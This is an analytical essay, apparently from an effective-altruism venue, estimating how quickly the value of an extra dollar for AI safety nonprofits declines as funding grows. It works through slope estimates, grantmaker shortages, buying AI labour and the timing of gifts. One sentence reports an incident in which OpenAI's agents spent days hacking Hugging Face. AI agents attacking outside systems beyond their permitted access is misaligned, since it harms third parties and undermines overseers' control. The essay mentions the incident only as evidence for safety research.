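The most specific guess comes from the informal estimate of spring 2026, when AI safety nonprofits were using about $1 billion a year. The estimator thought that the remaining opportunities were good but several times worse than the average spending, and that marginal effectiveness would probably decline by about "half again" if the rate of giving doubled. This most naturally means that the value of an extra dollar, which had already fallen a lot, would halve, giving a slope of 1. But "half again" can also mean "one and a half times". If doubling the rate of giving made a given amount of good cost one and a half times as much, the slope would be only 0.58.

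The comparison with average spending helps to choose between these readings. Under a constant slope η below 1, the average dollar does 1/(1 − η) times as much good as the marginal one. If "several times" means three to five, the slope is between 0.67 and 0.8. A slope of 0.58 would make the average dollar only 2.4 times as good, which hardly counts as several. With a slope of exactly 1, the ratio depends on where the decline begins. If the first $50 million of the $1 billion is equally good and returns are logarithmic after that, the average dollar is four times as good as the marginal one. The two parts of the guess are therefore most consistent with each other if the slope is between 0.7 and 1.

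The estimator gave two reasons for the decline. The best people and organisations get money first, and the first people to work in a field take up its most important problems. Because of the second reason, growing the field from 0 to 100 people would achieve more than growing it from 900 to 1,000, even if every researcher were equally skilled.

A member of a university effective altruism group made a similar guess in an essay about the money expected from Anthropic's staff. They warned that the rate is hard to estimate, and suggested that doubling a cause's funding might halve the cost-effectiveness of the marginal opportunity. This also implies a slope of 1, but they were discussing causes in general and claimed only that the figure wasn't far-fetched.

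In a debate about how much risk altruists should take, one commenter argued for a much shallower decline. He preferred a 10% chance of $15 billion to a certain $1 billion. He calculated that the safe option would be better only if the extra $15 billion cut marginal cost-effectiveness by a factor of about three or more, and he didn't believe it would. He put effective altruists' total funds at about $20 billion at the time, so the extra money would multiply them by 1.75, and a threefold cut would require a slope of about 2. He thought the slope was closer to 0, because funders could find large projects about as cost-effective as the last dollar they were already spending, such as buying a big stake in the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

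The other person in the debate replied that a controlling stake would tie up more than $200 billion, roughly 100 times as much as anyone had ever spent on targeted alignment work, so it would have to be extremely valuable to compete. The commenter's evidence from global health was not strong either. He noted that Open Philanthropy's bar for global health funding had not changed drastically when its assets did, but the bar roughly doubled after the losses of 2022.

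| Guess or assumption | Effect of doubling the funding on an extra dollar | Slope η |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 estimate, natural reading | Loses half its value | 1 |
| Spring 2026 estimate, "one and a half times" reading | Loses a third of its value | 0.58 |
| Essay on money from Anthropic's staff | Loses half its value | 1 |
| Open Philanthropy's default assumption | Loses half its value | 1 |
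| Carol N's rule of proportional impact | Loses half its value | 1 |
| Commenter who favoured the gamble | Loses less than three quarters, perhaps very little | Below 2, perhaps near 0 |

The agreement on 1 is weaker evidence than it appears, because Open Philanthropy and Carol N only assumed that value. The essay says it follows an earlier essay on giving before the Anthropic money arrives. All of them may be repeating a convention rather than confirming it.

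"Half" is also a round number. People who expect losses of 40% and 60% might both say "about half", but their slopes would be 0.74 and 1.3. Even if we trust the guesses completely, they support a range of roughly 0.7 to 1.3. The crude calculation from Open Philanthropy's bars gave about 1.2, and the historical study of young scientific fields suggested 0.5. A slope of 1 is a sensible starting point, but 0.6 or 1.4 would not be surprising.

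### Basis points per billion dollars

The informal estimate from mid-2026 gives an absolute figure for marginal cost-effectiveness. According to it, an extra $1 billion given to AI safety nonprofits would do about as much good as reducing the probability of an AI takeover by 15 basis points, or about $67 million per basis point. The estimator stated many of the essay's claims boldly to provoke disagreement, and warned that many were uncertain and unjustified.

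We can check whether the figure is plausible by applying it to a full year's giving. At that rate, the $1.6 billion that donors will give in 2026 would reduce the risk by 24 basis points. But most of this money is not marginal. If the average dollar does four times as much good as the marginal one, the year's giving reduces the risk by about 1 percentage point. People who think an AI takeover is a serious possibility might find this believable. Those who consider it very unlikely will think it much too high, and someone who puts the whole risk at 0.5% would have to reject it, because the reduction would be larger than the risk.

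The 2021 estimate for Open Philanthropy's last dollar was $20 billion per basis point, assuming a cautious plan to spend billions on biosecurity. The new figure is 300 times lower. If the two figures reflected a trend, the value of a marginal dollar would have roughly tripled every year for five years, while the field's funding grew many times over. The spring estimator, by contrast, thought the easiest opportunities were gone.

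The two figures estimate different things. The first is a deliberately pessimistic estimate for one very large programme, and the second is a best guess for the next dollar given to existing AI safety groups. They also cover different outcomes, since an AI takeover might leave people alive, and the newer figure includes other benefits treated as equivalent to preventing a takeover.

Ordinary differences of this kind can easily account for a factor of 300. Suppose that caution made the 2021 figure ten times too high, that AI safety was ten times as cost-effective as the biosecurity programme, and that a dollar at the present level of spending does three times as much good as a dollar at the end of a programme costing billions. These invented factors multiply to 300 even if nothing changed between 2021 and 2026.

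Willingness to pay is a third kind of number that can add to the confusion. The forum thread *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01*% … was about how much effective altruists should be willing to pay for a basis point, which is different from what a basis point costs. One contributor argued that the community might be setting its price too low, because its talented people would probably bring in much more money later. If so, the highest price worth paying would rise even though no project had become more or less effective. Another participant was more interested in how people arrived at their numbers than in the numbers.

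The 2026 figure could still become useful if the same person repeated the exercise in the same way. If the estimate fell from 15 basis points per $1 billion to 10, the implied decline would be a third. Even if both estimates were five times too high, that would matter little, because the error would cancel. The estimator also thinks that philanthropists could later buy AI labour at around 4 basis points per $1 billion. If that option is real and large enough, marginal cost-effectiveness would stop falling at about a quarter of its present level.

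### What distorts these judgements

A change in the applicants can look like a change in the slope. Before November 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund accepted anything that scored at least 2.0, but it never spent as much as $7.5 million in six months because it didn't receive enough good applications. By August 2023, more and better people had applied, and the fund could have spent that much with the same threshold. Someone who compared only the spending and threshold in the two periods would conclude that marginal returns don't decline as spending rises, even though the fund's returns may have been diminishing steeply all along.

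The judges change as well. In her reflections, Bergal lists two managers who left, three who joined and left, and others who came as guests, most of them working only a few hours a week. Managers serving at the same time also disagreed about marginal grants. One strongly supported a $99,330 grant to a group that maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety, while two others who had examined the application doubted that it met the bar. The grant passed in a vote. The fund tended to approve projects that one manager loved and others felt neutral about, on the theory that great successes rarely please everyone. That may be wise, but it means a score near the bar can reflect either mild approval from everyone or enthusiasm from one person.

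Most of the lists are also appeals for money. The August 2023 post included a request for donations, which Open Philanthropy was matching at $2 for every $1. The new Transformative AI Fund is also asking for donations and says it could use several times its $1 million seed grant. A fund that wants donations has an incentive to believe that its next dollar will do nearly as much good as its last. People who urge donors to give early have the opposite incentive, since their case is stronger if returns diminish quickly. These incentives can affect which estimates get published even if everyone is sincere.

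### Scoring old and new grants together

Grantmakers could reduce most of these problems by mixing applications from different years and rescoring them without knowing the dates. One review of ways to set a standard for existential-risk spending judged randomised trials impossible but comparisons of relative value feasible. A panel would only have to say how many dollars on one project would do as much good as $1 on another, without estimating basis points.

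The exercise should have two parts. The panel would measure the slope by comparing applications from a single year that a fund would have accepted at different budgets, and the annual decline by comparing applications close to the bar in successive years. Together, the two results would show how much opportunities had improved. Suppose the slope is 0.8, funding doubled during the year, and marginal cost-effectiveness fell by 15%. Funding growth alone would have left an extra dollar with 57% of its value, but the dollar kept 85%, so opportunities must have improved by about 48%.

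Keeping the panel blind would be difficult. A proposal that mentions GPT-4 can't come from 2021, and judges will know which ideas later succeeded. Bergal and colleagues give an example of how opinions drift. In early 2022 Linchuan Zhang recommended $200,000 for three engineers to build Manifold Markets, a forecasting site. Zhang was unsure about the grant at first, later felt very good about it, and by June 2023 was more confused about its value, partly because money had become scarcer and $200,000 now meant giving up more. A panel would have to ignore the project's later success and the present supply of money, and judge only how much good each dollar could have been expected to do at the time.

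Privacy is another obstacle. The Long-Term Future Fund paid 141 grantees between May 2023 and March 2024, and 25 of them asked for anonymity in its public reports. Editors would need to remove names while keeping enough information about each applicant's ability for the scores to be meaningful.

Smaller changes in value take more applications to detect. If judged values typically differ from the middle of the group by a factor of three, about 20 applications from each year would be enough to detect a halving of value at twice the standard error. Detecting a 20% fall would take nearly 200 from each year. The Long-Term Future Fund received 825 applications in eleven months, but far fewer were near the bar.

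Lightcone Commons could start on a smaller scale. It has imported many of the old fund's applications with the applicants' permission, and it plans several rounds a year. If each round included a few of the same old applications, evaluators would rank them among the new ones without needing to remember their earlier standards. To estimate the rate of change as well as its direction, the organisers would also have to ask how many dollars each evaluator would trade between projects ranked next to each other.

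## Opportunities that appear, expand or close

The value of an extra dollar may not fall when funding rises, because opportunities can improve at the same time. If the slope is 1, doubling funding halves that value when opportunities stay the same. If opportunities improved by 100%, the value wouldn't fall at all, and if they got 20% worse, it would fall by 60%. Nobody has measured how fast opportunities in AI safety are improving or getting worse. Most of the evidence is about the direction of change, and the few available figures are grantmakers' judgements.

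### Organisations that can absorb more money

A field's **absorptive capacity** is the amount it can spend in a year without paying for work below a given standard. It grows as organisations hire managers, train researchers and develop plans, all of which take time. Early funding for MATS, the research training programme, created room for later donors to spend far more. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to what was then a side project by some students connected with Stanford, according to Berger's account, quoted in Julian Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026). By 2025 it was giving MATS about $60 million over two to three years, according to a talk by the head of the funding platform Manifund (2025).

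Berger estimated in 2024 that the supply of grants above the bar was growing by about 50% a year. Under the Pareto assumption, this implies annual opportunity growth of 50% if the slope is 1, or 33% if it is 0.7.

A later judgement implies that opportunities grew faster. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled its staff in a year and roughly tripled its grants. An essay on the blog The Counterfactual quotes a grantmaker who thought the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same, both at the margin and at the top. With a slope of 1, tripling the money would by itself have cut the value of a marginal dollar by two thirds, so opportunities must have improved by 200% to prevent any fall.

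It would be rash to expect 200% every year. The team was judging its own grants while trying to recruit, and it had a backlog from its slow expansion in 2024, which new staff can clear only once. But Hazell thought some parts of the field were not yet showing strong diminishing returns. He had seen exciting projects turn up after a week's look at an unexplored area, which suggests that at least some of the growth came from looking harder.

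### Better tools and clearer problems

AI systems that write code and run experiments let a safety researcher do more in a year, but she also needs more computing power. If, to use invented numbers, these tools raised her output by 40% and her total cost by 25%, a dollar spent on her work would buy 12% more research (1.4/1.25 = 1.12). The real effect is probably positive too, since researchers can decline to use tools that aren't worth their cost. The same tools speed up the development of more powerful AI, which could cancel part of the benefit.

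More capable systems also give researchers real failures to study. Redwood Research's chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ten years ago, researchers could only speculate about such behaviour. With this kind of evidence, they can put less effort into problems that may never arise.

A problem that is clear to safety researchers is usually clear to companies and governments too. If a company starts paying for work that a charity would otherwise have done, a donor loses an opportunity, even though the world is better off. If her measure of funding leaves out the company's spending, the loss will look like a fall in the quality of opportunities.

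### Spending on capabilities

Some donors judge neglectedness by comparing safety spending with spending on making AI more powerful. The head of Manifund put the ratio in 2025 at 100 to 1,000 dollars on AI for every dollar on safety, and expected it to shift towards safety as more people noticed the danger. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (March 2026) roughly estimated staffing at AI companies and called investment in safety roles a "rounding error" by comparison. Both estimates describe a single point in time, but the decline rate depends on how the balance is changing.

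On the broadest measure, the ratio of large technology companies' capital spending to philanthropic safety funding, AI safety became less neglected in 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*), while philanthropic safety funding roughly tripled. If safety funding was $540 million in 2025 and is $1.6 billion in 2026, the ratio fell from about 760 to about 450.

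A narrower measure of AI spending may give a different answer. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year but that most of the resulting computing power probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories. A donor who worries about the most powerful models might therefore prefer to compare safety funding with the cost of training them. Manifund's talk cites growth in that cost of 2–5 times a year. Safety funding has grown by an average factor of about 1.8 a year since 2017, so by this measure safety has probably become more neglected over the long run, though the ratio could have moved either way in 2026. The gap between safety funding and AI spending is also much smaller by this measure. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, about eight times that year's philanthropic safety funding, though Anthropic is only one company.

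Rising capabilities spending makes a dollar of safety funding more valuable if it creates new safety problems in proportion. The supply of opportunities would then have grown by 77% in 2026, and with a slope of 1, the good that a dollar could do at a fixed level of funding would also have grown by 77%.

Suppose instead that success depends only on the ratio of safety spending, F, to capabilities spending, C. When C rises, a safety dollar changes the ratio by less, but the ratio is also lower, so a given change in it matters more. If returns to the ratio are logarithmic (a slope of 1), these two effects cancel. The good done is then log F − log C, so an extra safety dollar adds 1/F whatever C is. With a slope of 0.5, a 77% rise in C would make a safety dollar about 25% less valuable, and with a slope of 1.5 it would make it 33% more valuable. Growth in capabilities spending is therefore a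 weaker reason for optimism about later dollars than it first appears.

### Decisions that close and projects that take years

Some opportunities end on a particular date. A donor can help shape a bill before legislators vote on it, but afterwards can only try to have it amended. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid technological progress will force important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, including some about new weapons and AI-enabled autocracies.

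With a slope of 1, a dollar will do 20% less good next year if decisions that close this year account for a fifth of the field's opportunities at every level of quality and nothing replaces them. New decisions will replace some of them, so the net effect depends on whether later decisions are as easy to influence. They may be harder to influence because many safety researchers now work at or alongside the leading AI companies, and these researchers would probably have less influence if governments took over AI development or Chinese companies took the lead.

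Other work has to start early because it takes so long. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes a paper on how governments could halt dangerous AI development. According to the paper, the mechanisms for this in AI chips must exist before anyone needs them, and tracking the world's AI hardware will get harder the longer governments wait.

The hazard rate already covers the chance that transformative AI arrives while a donor waits a year. Waiting reduces the value of long projects further only if it also lowers their chance of finishing before AI arrives, as it would if AI were equally likely to arrive in each of the next ten years.

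| Length of project | Chance of finishing in time if it starts now | Chance if it starts next year and AI hasn't arrived by then | Loss beyond the hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 60% | 56% | 7% |
| 8 years | 20% | 11% | 44% |

If the hazard rate were the same every year, next year's donor would face the same odds as this year's, and long projects would lose nothing extra. The figures in the last column therefore result entirely from the assumption that AI will arrive within ten years. A donor who expects no such deadline has no reason here to lower her estimate of next year's opportunities.

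### Shortages of grantmakers, founders and managers

Hazell estimated, with low confidence, that 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. While he worked at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the funding bar wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to evaluate them. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, his former colleague Luke Muehlhauser (2026) expected each new recruit to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, the field would need another 16 to 53 grantmakers to double its $1.6 billion a year. According to Muehlhauser, when one fewer person is hired, the money they would have moved usually goes unspent for another year.

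Several readers were unconvinced. The writer Scott Alexander, who has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that he thought could make good use of an extra $10 million. The fund's temporary evaluators allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation, and he didn't see why Coefficient Giving found this so difficult. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want money from other funders, some could use more money well, but not well enough to meet the funding bar, and others were waiting in a queue. His team also wanted to spend more time designing new organisations and finding people to lead them, which takes far more work per dollar than responding to applications.

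Another reader, Marcus Abramovitch, calculated that there were about 28 people working in AI safety for each grantmaker, which he didn't consider a heavy load. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the relevant number was how many people could enter the field if they got funding. That reply seems right for new organisations, but Abramovitch's point is stronger for renewals, where the grantee is already well known.

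Hiring more grantmakers doesn't remove every shortage. Coefficient Giving can take on recent graduates only as fast as it finds experienced people to manage them, and new organisations need founders. Coefficient Giving recently started Project Tailwind to recruit founders, and hopes many will come from the AI companies. Funders can also move money faster by investigating less, though this may let in weaker projects. In June 2026 Hazell thought grantmakers were already demanding less rigour than a year earlier.

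The decline rate depends partly on whether the staff shortage is getting worse. If the shortage is equally severe in both years, it lowers the value of a dollar in both and doesn't affect the comparison. If money grows much faster than staff, a dollar given through a large grantmaker will do less next year. A slope estimated from a fund with a fixed number of staff may already include this effect, in which case adding it separately would count it twice. The shortage also delays some of this year's spending until next year.

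### Buying AI labour

Human organisations grow slowly, but once an AI system can do a particular job, a buyer can run as many equally skilled copies as she can pay for. Some people therefore propose saving money until AI is rapidly accelerating its own progress, then paying for AI systems to do safety research. MacAskill's case for waiting also depends on spending the money in that period.

The mid-2026 estimator's figures imply that giving $1 million to AI safety nonprofits today is worth 1.5 millionths as much as preventing an AI takeover, while setting aside $1 million to buy AI labour is worth 0.4 millionths as much. The estimator thought that AI labour could absorb tens of billions of present dollars at about this lower rate, but called the figure very unstable.

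The 0.4 is the value of $1 million *today*, and it already includes investment growth. If the money grows tenfold before anyone spends it, $10 million will buy 0.4 millionths, and each $1 million spent then will buy only 0.04 millionths. The fall from 1.5 to 0.4 is not a decline rate, because it doesn't cover a stated number of years and a donor who applied it to her grown investments would count their growth twice.

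#### How one large use creates a floor

If AI labour can absorb tens of billions of dollars, funders should stop adding to nonprofits once the marginal dollar there does no more good than a dollar saved for AI labour. How much nonprofits would receive before that point depends on how steeply marginal value declines. The table starts from $1.6 billion a year and assumes that opportunities stay the same. The last column uses the estimator's suggestion that better investing might raise the value of saving from 0.4 to 1.

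| Slope | Yearly funding at which nonprofits reach a floor of 0.4 | Yearly funding at which they reach a floor of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $10.6 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 1 | $6.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 1.3 | $4.4 billion | $2.2 billion |

The floor falls each year because a dollar received a year later has one less year to grow. With a 50% return, $1 million received next year is equivalent to $670,000 today, so saving it for AI labour is worth about 0.27 millionths, a third less than saving $1 million received today. This fall exactly cancels the 50% return, so a donor at the floor is indifferent between giving now and investing for a year. Her savings will still be useful when transformative AI arrives, because she plans to spend them then.

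A floor on marginal value also has to hold for enough spending. The estimator thought that AI safety philanthropists would eventually have more than $100 billion in present value, while funding nonprofits until superintelligence would cost only about $7 billion. If AI labour could absorb just $10 billion, most of the money would still lack good uses, and marginal value would soon start falling again.

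There are good reasons to doubt that the floor exists. The estimator wasn't sure that philanthropists could buy computing power at the crucial time or use it well. The spring estimator had seen few promising proposals for very large sums, and warned that AI labour could be important without being a good use of $10 billion. The figure of 1 also depends on extraordinary investment returns. One reader objected that hundreds of billions of dollars could not earn what small, successful funds have earned recently, and that borrowing to invest more risks losing everything.

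The estimator considered an even more speculative use, in which philanthropists would buy control of distant galaxies after an intelligence explosion. The estimate was about 0.5 millionths per $1 million, assuming that their share of the world's wealth first grows 150-fold. But the estimator thought such purchases were unlikely to be possible, so it would be unwise to rely on them as a second lower bound on cost-effectiveness.

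### Politics and mass media

The Counterfactual's essay argues that existing political groups and the mass media can absorb billions of dollars, but that safety research cannot, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. It contrasts the AI industry's $105 million of federal lobbying in 2025 with $310,000 spent by the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm.

In the United States, charities can do only limited lobbying. Another class of nonprofits can lobby freely, but gifts to them aren't tax-deductible. According to one essay for donors, a donor who earns $5 million a year and gives $1 million to a charity recovers about $341,000 in federal tax. She could give about $659,000 to a lobbying group at the same personal cost, so that group would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to match the charity.

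Some people think political opportunities are much better than that. In *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, a forum thread from October 2025, Stein-Perlman wrote that some gifts to politicians and political committees seemed five times as impactful as gifts to the best lobbying groups. He advises donors, and this was his impression rather than a published calculation. Gifts to candidates also have legal limits, so an excellent opportunity of this kind may absorb very little money and can't stop marginal cost-effectiveness from falling as funding grows.

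Part of the shortage may already be easing. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that the associated Public First Action has passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. An opposing super PAC connected with OpenAI has $125 million. New money from opponents can make an extra dollar for safety either more or less useful, for the same reason that growth in capabilities spending can.

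The Counterfactual also proposes spending billions on films, advertising and other ways of making voters care about AI. In a spring 2026 survey of American voters, AI ranked near the bottom of 30 issues at 24%, compared with 84% for the cost of living. A recent documentary about AI risk sold only about 64,000 cinema tickets in the United States. The essay contrasts this with *The Social Dilemma*, a film about social media that reached 100 million households on Netflix, and notes that a blockbuster costs $200–300 million to make and market.

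These examples show that the media can spend the money, but a floor also requires that the spending do enough good. A $250 million film would have to reduce the chance of an AI takeover by almost 4 basis points to match the estimator's marginal nonprofit, or by 1 basis point to match AI labour. The essay doesn't estimate a film's effect on laws or risk, and the documentary's poor sales suggest that audiences may not come. A funder could test the idea on a smaller scale first. One reader suggested spending $1 million on six months of trials before anyone planned to spend $100 million.

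### Is the field underfunded by orders of magnitude?

Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), puts global AI safety spending in 2024 at just over $100 million and calculates that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times that amount. If AI safety is this underfunded, one might expect marginal returns to stay high for years.

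The calculation relies on Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* In this economic model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. They should spend on reducing the risk until another dollar spent that way is worth no more than a dollar of consumption. The best share of income to spend, s, then satisfies

s/(1 − s) = ε × δ × V

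Here ε is the percentage fall in risk for each 1% rise in spending, δ is the remaining risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which makes V about 180. With ε at 0.01 and δ at 1%, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

For more detailed results, Jones has to specify how spending reduces risk, and assumes the curve

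δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)

where x is the share of GDP spent, δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove, and a is the effectiveness of spending. In the main case, δ₀ is 1%, half of the risk is removable, and one year's entire GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average was 8.1%, but the best amount was zero in a third of them. In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100 billion a year "straightforward to justify". He later told Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give an exact figure but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

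The ratio of 3,000 is out of date. One per cent of American GDP is about $310 billion, or roughly 190 times what donors will give to AI safety nonprofits in 2026. The ratio also compares spending by society as a whole with a total that leaves out most company and government spending. A commenter objected that a value of $10 million per life is a poor guide for a philanthropist if charities can save a life in a poor country for about $5,000. The post's author replied that Jones was using the government's standards to persuade policymakers. That is fair, but it means donors can't use the model to compare AI safety with their other options.

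Even if $310 billion were exactly the right level, we could not infer the slope from it, because the optimum depends on the value of a dollar at that level, and many different curves pass through that point.

| How returns diminish | Good done by an extra dollar now, compared with one at $310 billion | Fall in marginal value if present funding doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's curve with his main value for effectiveness | 1.07 times | Less than 0.1% |
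| Constant slope of 0.5 | About 14 times | 29% |
| Constant slope of 1 | About 190 times | 50% |

Jones's curve is almost flat at today's spending of $1.6 billion, which is only about 0.005% of GDP. The slope rises in proportion to spending, from about 0.0004 today to 1.1 if spending reached 15.8% of GDP. Jones chose the curve for convenience and did not estimate it from the results of safety spending. The curve also helps explain why spending nothing is best in so many of his simulations, because it gives even the first dollar a limited value. With any constant slope above zero, the first few dollars would be so valuable that spending nothing could never be best.

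## Calculating an annual rate

The table applies the formula to rough, assumed values for funding growth, the slope and opportunity growth. Each entry shows how much less good an extra dollar does after one year. None of the entries are published estimates.

| Funding growth | η = 0.5, opportunities unchanged | η = 1, opportunities unchanged | η = 0.5, opportunities improve 20% | η = 1, opportunities improve 20% |
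|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 12% | 23% | Rises 5% | 8% |
| 1.6 | 21% | 37.5% | 5% | 25% |
| 2 | 29% | 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 3 | 42% | 67% | 31% | 60% |

If funding grows by a factor of 1.6 and the slope is 1, a dollar keeps 1/1.6, or 62.5%, of its value. If opportunities also improve by 20%, it keeps 62.5% × 1.2, or 75%, so the decline is 25%.

Most informed guesses put the slope between 0.7 and 1.3, which favours the columns with η = 1. Opportunities have probably improved, and long-run funding growth, a factor of 1.7–1.8 a year, lies between the second and third rows. This suggests that marginal cost-effectiveness declines by about 25–40% in an ordinary year. The estimate is weakly supported, because several of the guesses about the slope may repeat one convention, and the assumed 20% annual growth in good opportunities is only a round number. If the supply of good grants were still growing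 by 50% a year, as Berger judged in 2024, the decline would be about 6–25%.

AI safety funding grew unusually fast in 2026. The November edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists about $566 million of giving in 2025 and a projected $1.85 billion in 2026, which is 3.3 times as much. However, five of its thirteen funders have a zero or a blank for 2025, and at least one blank is misleading, because the Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work in Asia and Europe, gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Among the eight funders with figures for both years, giving grew by a factor of 2.5. If the slope is 1 and opportunities improved by 20%, these two growth factors imply that marginal cost-effectiveness fell by between 52% and 63%. A donor deciding at the end of 2026 can no longer avoid that fall, so she needs to know how much funding will grow in 2027.

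Berger's 50% is growth in the supply of grants, so a donor has to convert it before using the formula unless the slope is 1. With a slope of 0.5, the 50% converts to 22%. If funding grows by a factor of 1.6, a donor who used the unconverted 50% would conclude that a dollar becomes 19% more valuable, when it actually becomes 3% less valuable.

### Which input matters most

Suppose funding grows by a factor of 1.8, the slope is 1 and opportunities improve by 20%. Marginal cost-effectiveness then declines by 33%. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

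| Input | Low value | Decline | High value | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding growth | 1.3 | 8% | 3 | 60% |
| Slope | 0.6 | 16% | 1.4 | 47% |
| Opportunity growth | −10% | 50% | 50% | 17% |

Funding growth makes the most difference to the annual rate. Donors know a fair amount about past growth, but next year's growth depends on when a few thousand shareholders decide to give. The range used here for opportunity growth is narrower, but the true value could be far outside it. If opportunities improved by 200%, as one grantmaker's account of technical safety grants implied, a dollar would become 67% more valuable.

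The slope matters more when funding grows quickly. If opportunities stay the same and funding grows by a factor of 1.1 in a year, increasing the slope from 0.7 to 1.3 raises the annual decline in marginal cost-effectiveness only from 6% to 12%. If funding triples, the same change raises the decline from 54% to 76%.

If the slope is very low, marginal cost-effectiveness could stop declining. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* cites a slope of 0.375 for GiveWell's charities. At that slope, a 20% improvement in opportunities fully offsets funding growth by a factor of 1.6, but the slope in AI safety is probably steeper.

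### Carrying ranges through the calculation

A donor who is unsure of all three inputs can calculate a range for the decline with a pocket calculator.

1. Write the formula in logarithms: ln(m₁/m₀) = −η × ln(funding growth) + ln(1 + opportunity growth).
2. Choose a range for each input that has, say, an 80% chance of containing the true value. For illustration, take 1.3 to 2.5 for funding growth, 0.6 to 1.4 for the slope and −4% to 50% for opportunity growth. The middle values are 1.8, 1 and 20%, which give a logarithm of −0.41.
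3. Find how far the logarithm moves when each input goes from the middle of its range to the edge. Here it moves by 0.33 for funding growth, 0.24 for the slope and 0.22 for opportunity growth.
4. Square these three numbers, add them and take the square root, which gives 0.46.
5. The logarithm therefore has about an 80% chance of being between −0.87 and 0.05. Converted back, that is anything from a 58% fall in value to a 6% rise.

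Combining the three worst values, and then the three best, would give a range from a 73% fall to a 28% rise. That is too wide, because the three inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once.

Step 4 assumes that the inputs are independent, but funders give more when they find better projects, so funding growth and opportunity growth tend to rise together. If the two were perfectly correlated, the estimated decline would narrow to between 14% and 49%. A donor may therefore learn more by thinking carefully about this correlation than by refining each range separately.

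To summarise the range in one number, she should average the share of its value that a dollar keeps. If a dollar is equally likely to keep 40% or 100% of its value, it keeps 70% on average, so she should use a decline of 30%. In the five-step example, the average decline is about 29%, compared with 33% from the middle values, because the good outcomes are further from the middle than the bad ones.

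### A jump that donors can foresee

A sudden rise in funding needs a separate calculation. In Jeff Kaufman's example from *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, other people's gifts to a charity jump from $1 million this year to $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give. Under logarithmic returns, giving it all this year adds ln(1.2/1), or 0.182 units of good, while giving it all next year adds ln(10.2/10), or 0.020 units.

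The early gift does about nine times as much good as waiting would. His first dollar does ten times as much, but the advantage shrinks a little as his gift uses up the charity's best options for the year. Giving everything now does 1.7 times as much good as splitting the money evenly, the alternative he considered. With a slope of 0.5, the early gift would do only three times as much good as waiting.

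Kaufman's reasons were practical. He had learned from running the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pathogens, that programmes take time to grow, and he regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it. When a reader asked how quickly returns diminish, he answered that his argument relied more on the fact that projects benefit from steady funding. This is still an argument about diminishing returns, but within one charity's yearly budget, where returns usually diminish faster than they do across a field.

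Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic might fail, that its staff might have to wait a long time to sell their shares, and that they might prefer other causes. His readers raised similar doubts. The next table shows roughly how much some of these doubts matter, assuming logarithmic returns and the same $200,000.

| What other donors give | Good done by giving now, compared with giving next year |
|---|---|
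| $1 million, then $10 million | 9.2 times |
| $1 million, then $4 million, because new donors spread out their gifts | 3.7 times |
| $1 million, then an even chance of $10 million or $1 million | 1.8 times |
| $4 million, then $7 million, because a large funder gives $3 million early | 1.7 times |

The new donors may well spread their gifts over several years. One reader said that in their position he would give only as much each year as he could deduct from his taxes. Another thought donors who cared about effectiveness would easily understand the case for giving early.

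Doubt about whether the money will arrive greatly reduces the advantage of giving now. If it doesn't arrive, a dollar next year is as valuable as a dollar this year, and that possibility accounts for most of the expected value of next year's dollar. Giving now therefore does less than twice as much good as giving next year. Averaging the funding instead would give $5.5 million for next year and wrongly imply that giving now does five times as much good. Even if the money has an 80% chance of arriving, giving now does only 3.5 times as much good.

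Readers disagreed widely about how much Anthropic's staff would give. One commenter guessed $250 million to $1 billion in total. Another replied that donors had already set aside far more than that, but worried that busy employees would put off their decisions until it was too late. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the historian Benjamin Soskis says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He expects more urgency this time because AI donors see both extreme danger and great promise.

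Crowding is no reason to give early to a charity that the new donors won't fund. One reader expected this to be the case for groups like PauseAI.

Large funders may also have moved some spending forward already, as Coefficient Giving has. The reader who raised this point checked whether a tenfold rise in funding was realistic. Effective altruist funding was about $900 million a year, so a tenfold rise would bring it to $9 billion a year, or 3% of Anthropic's value at the time.

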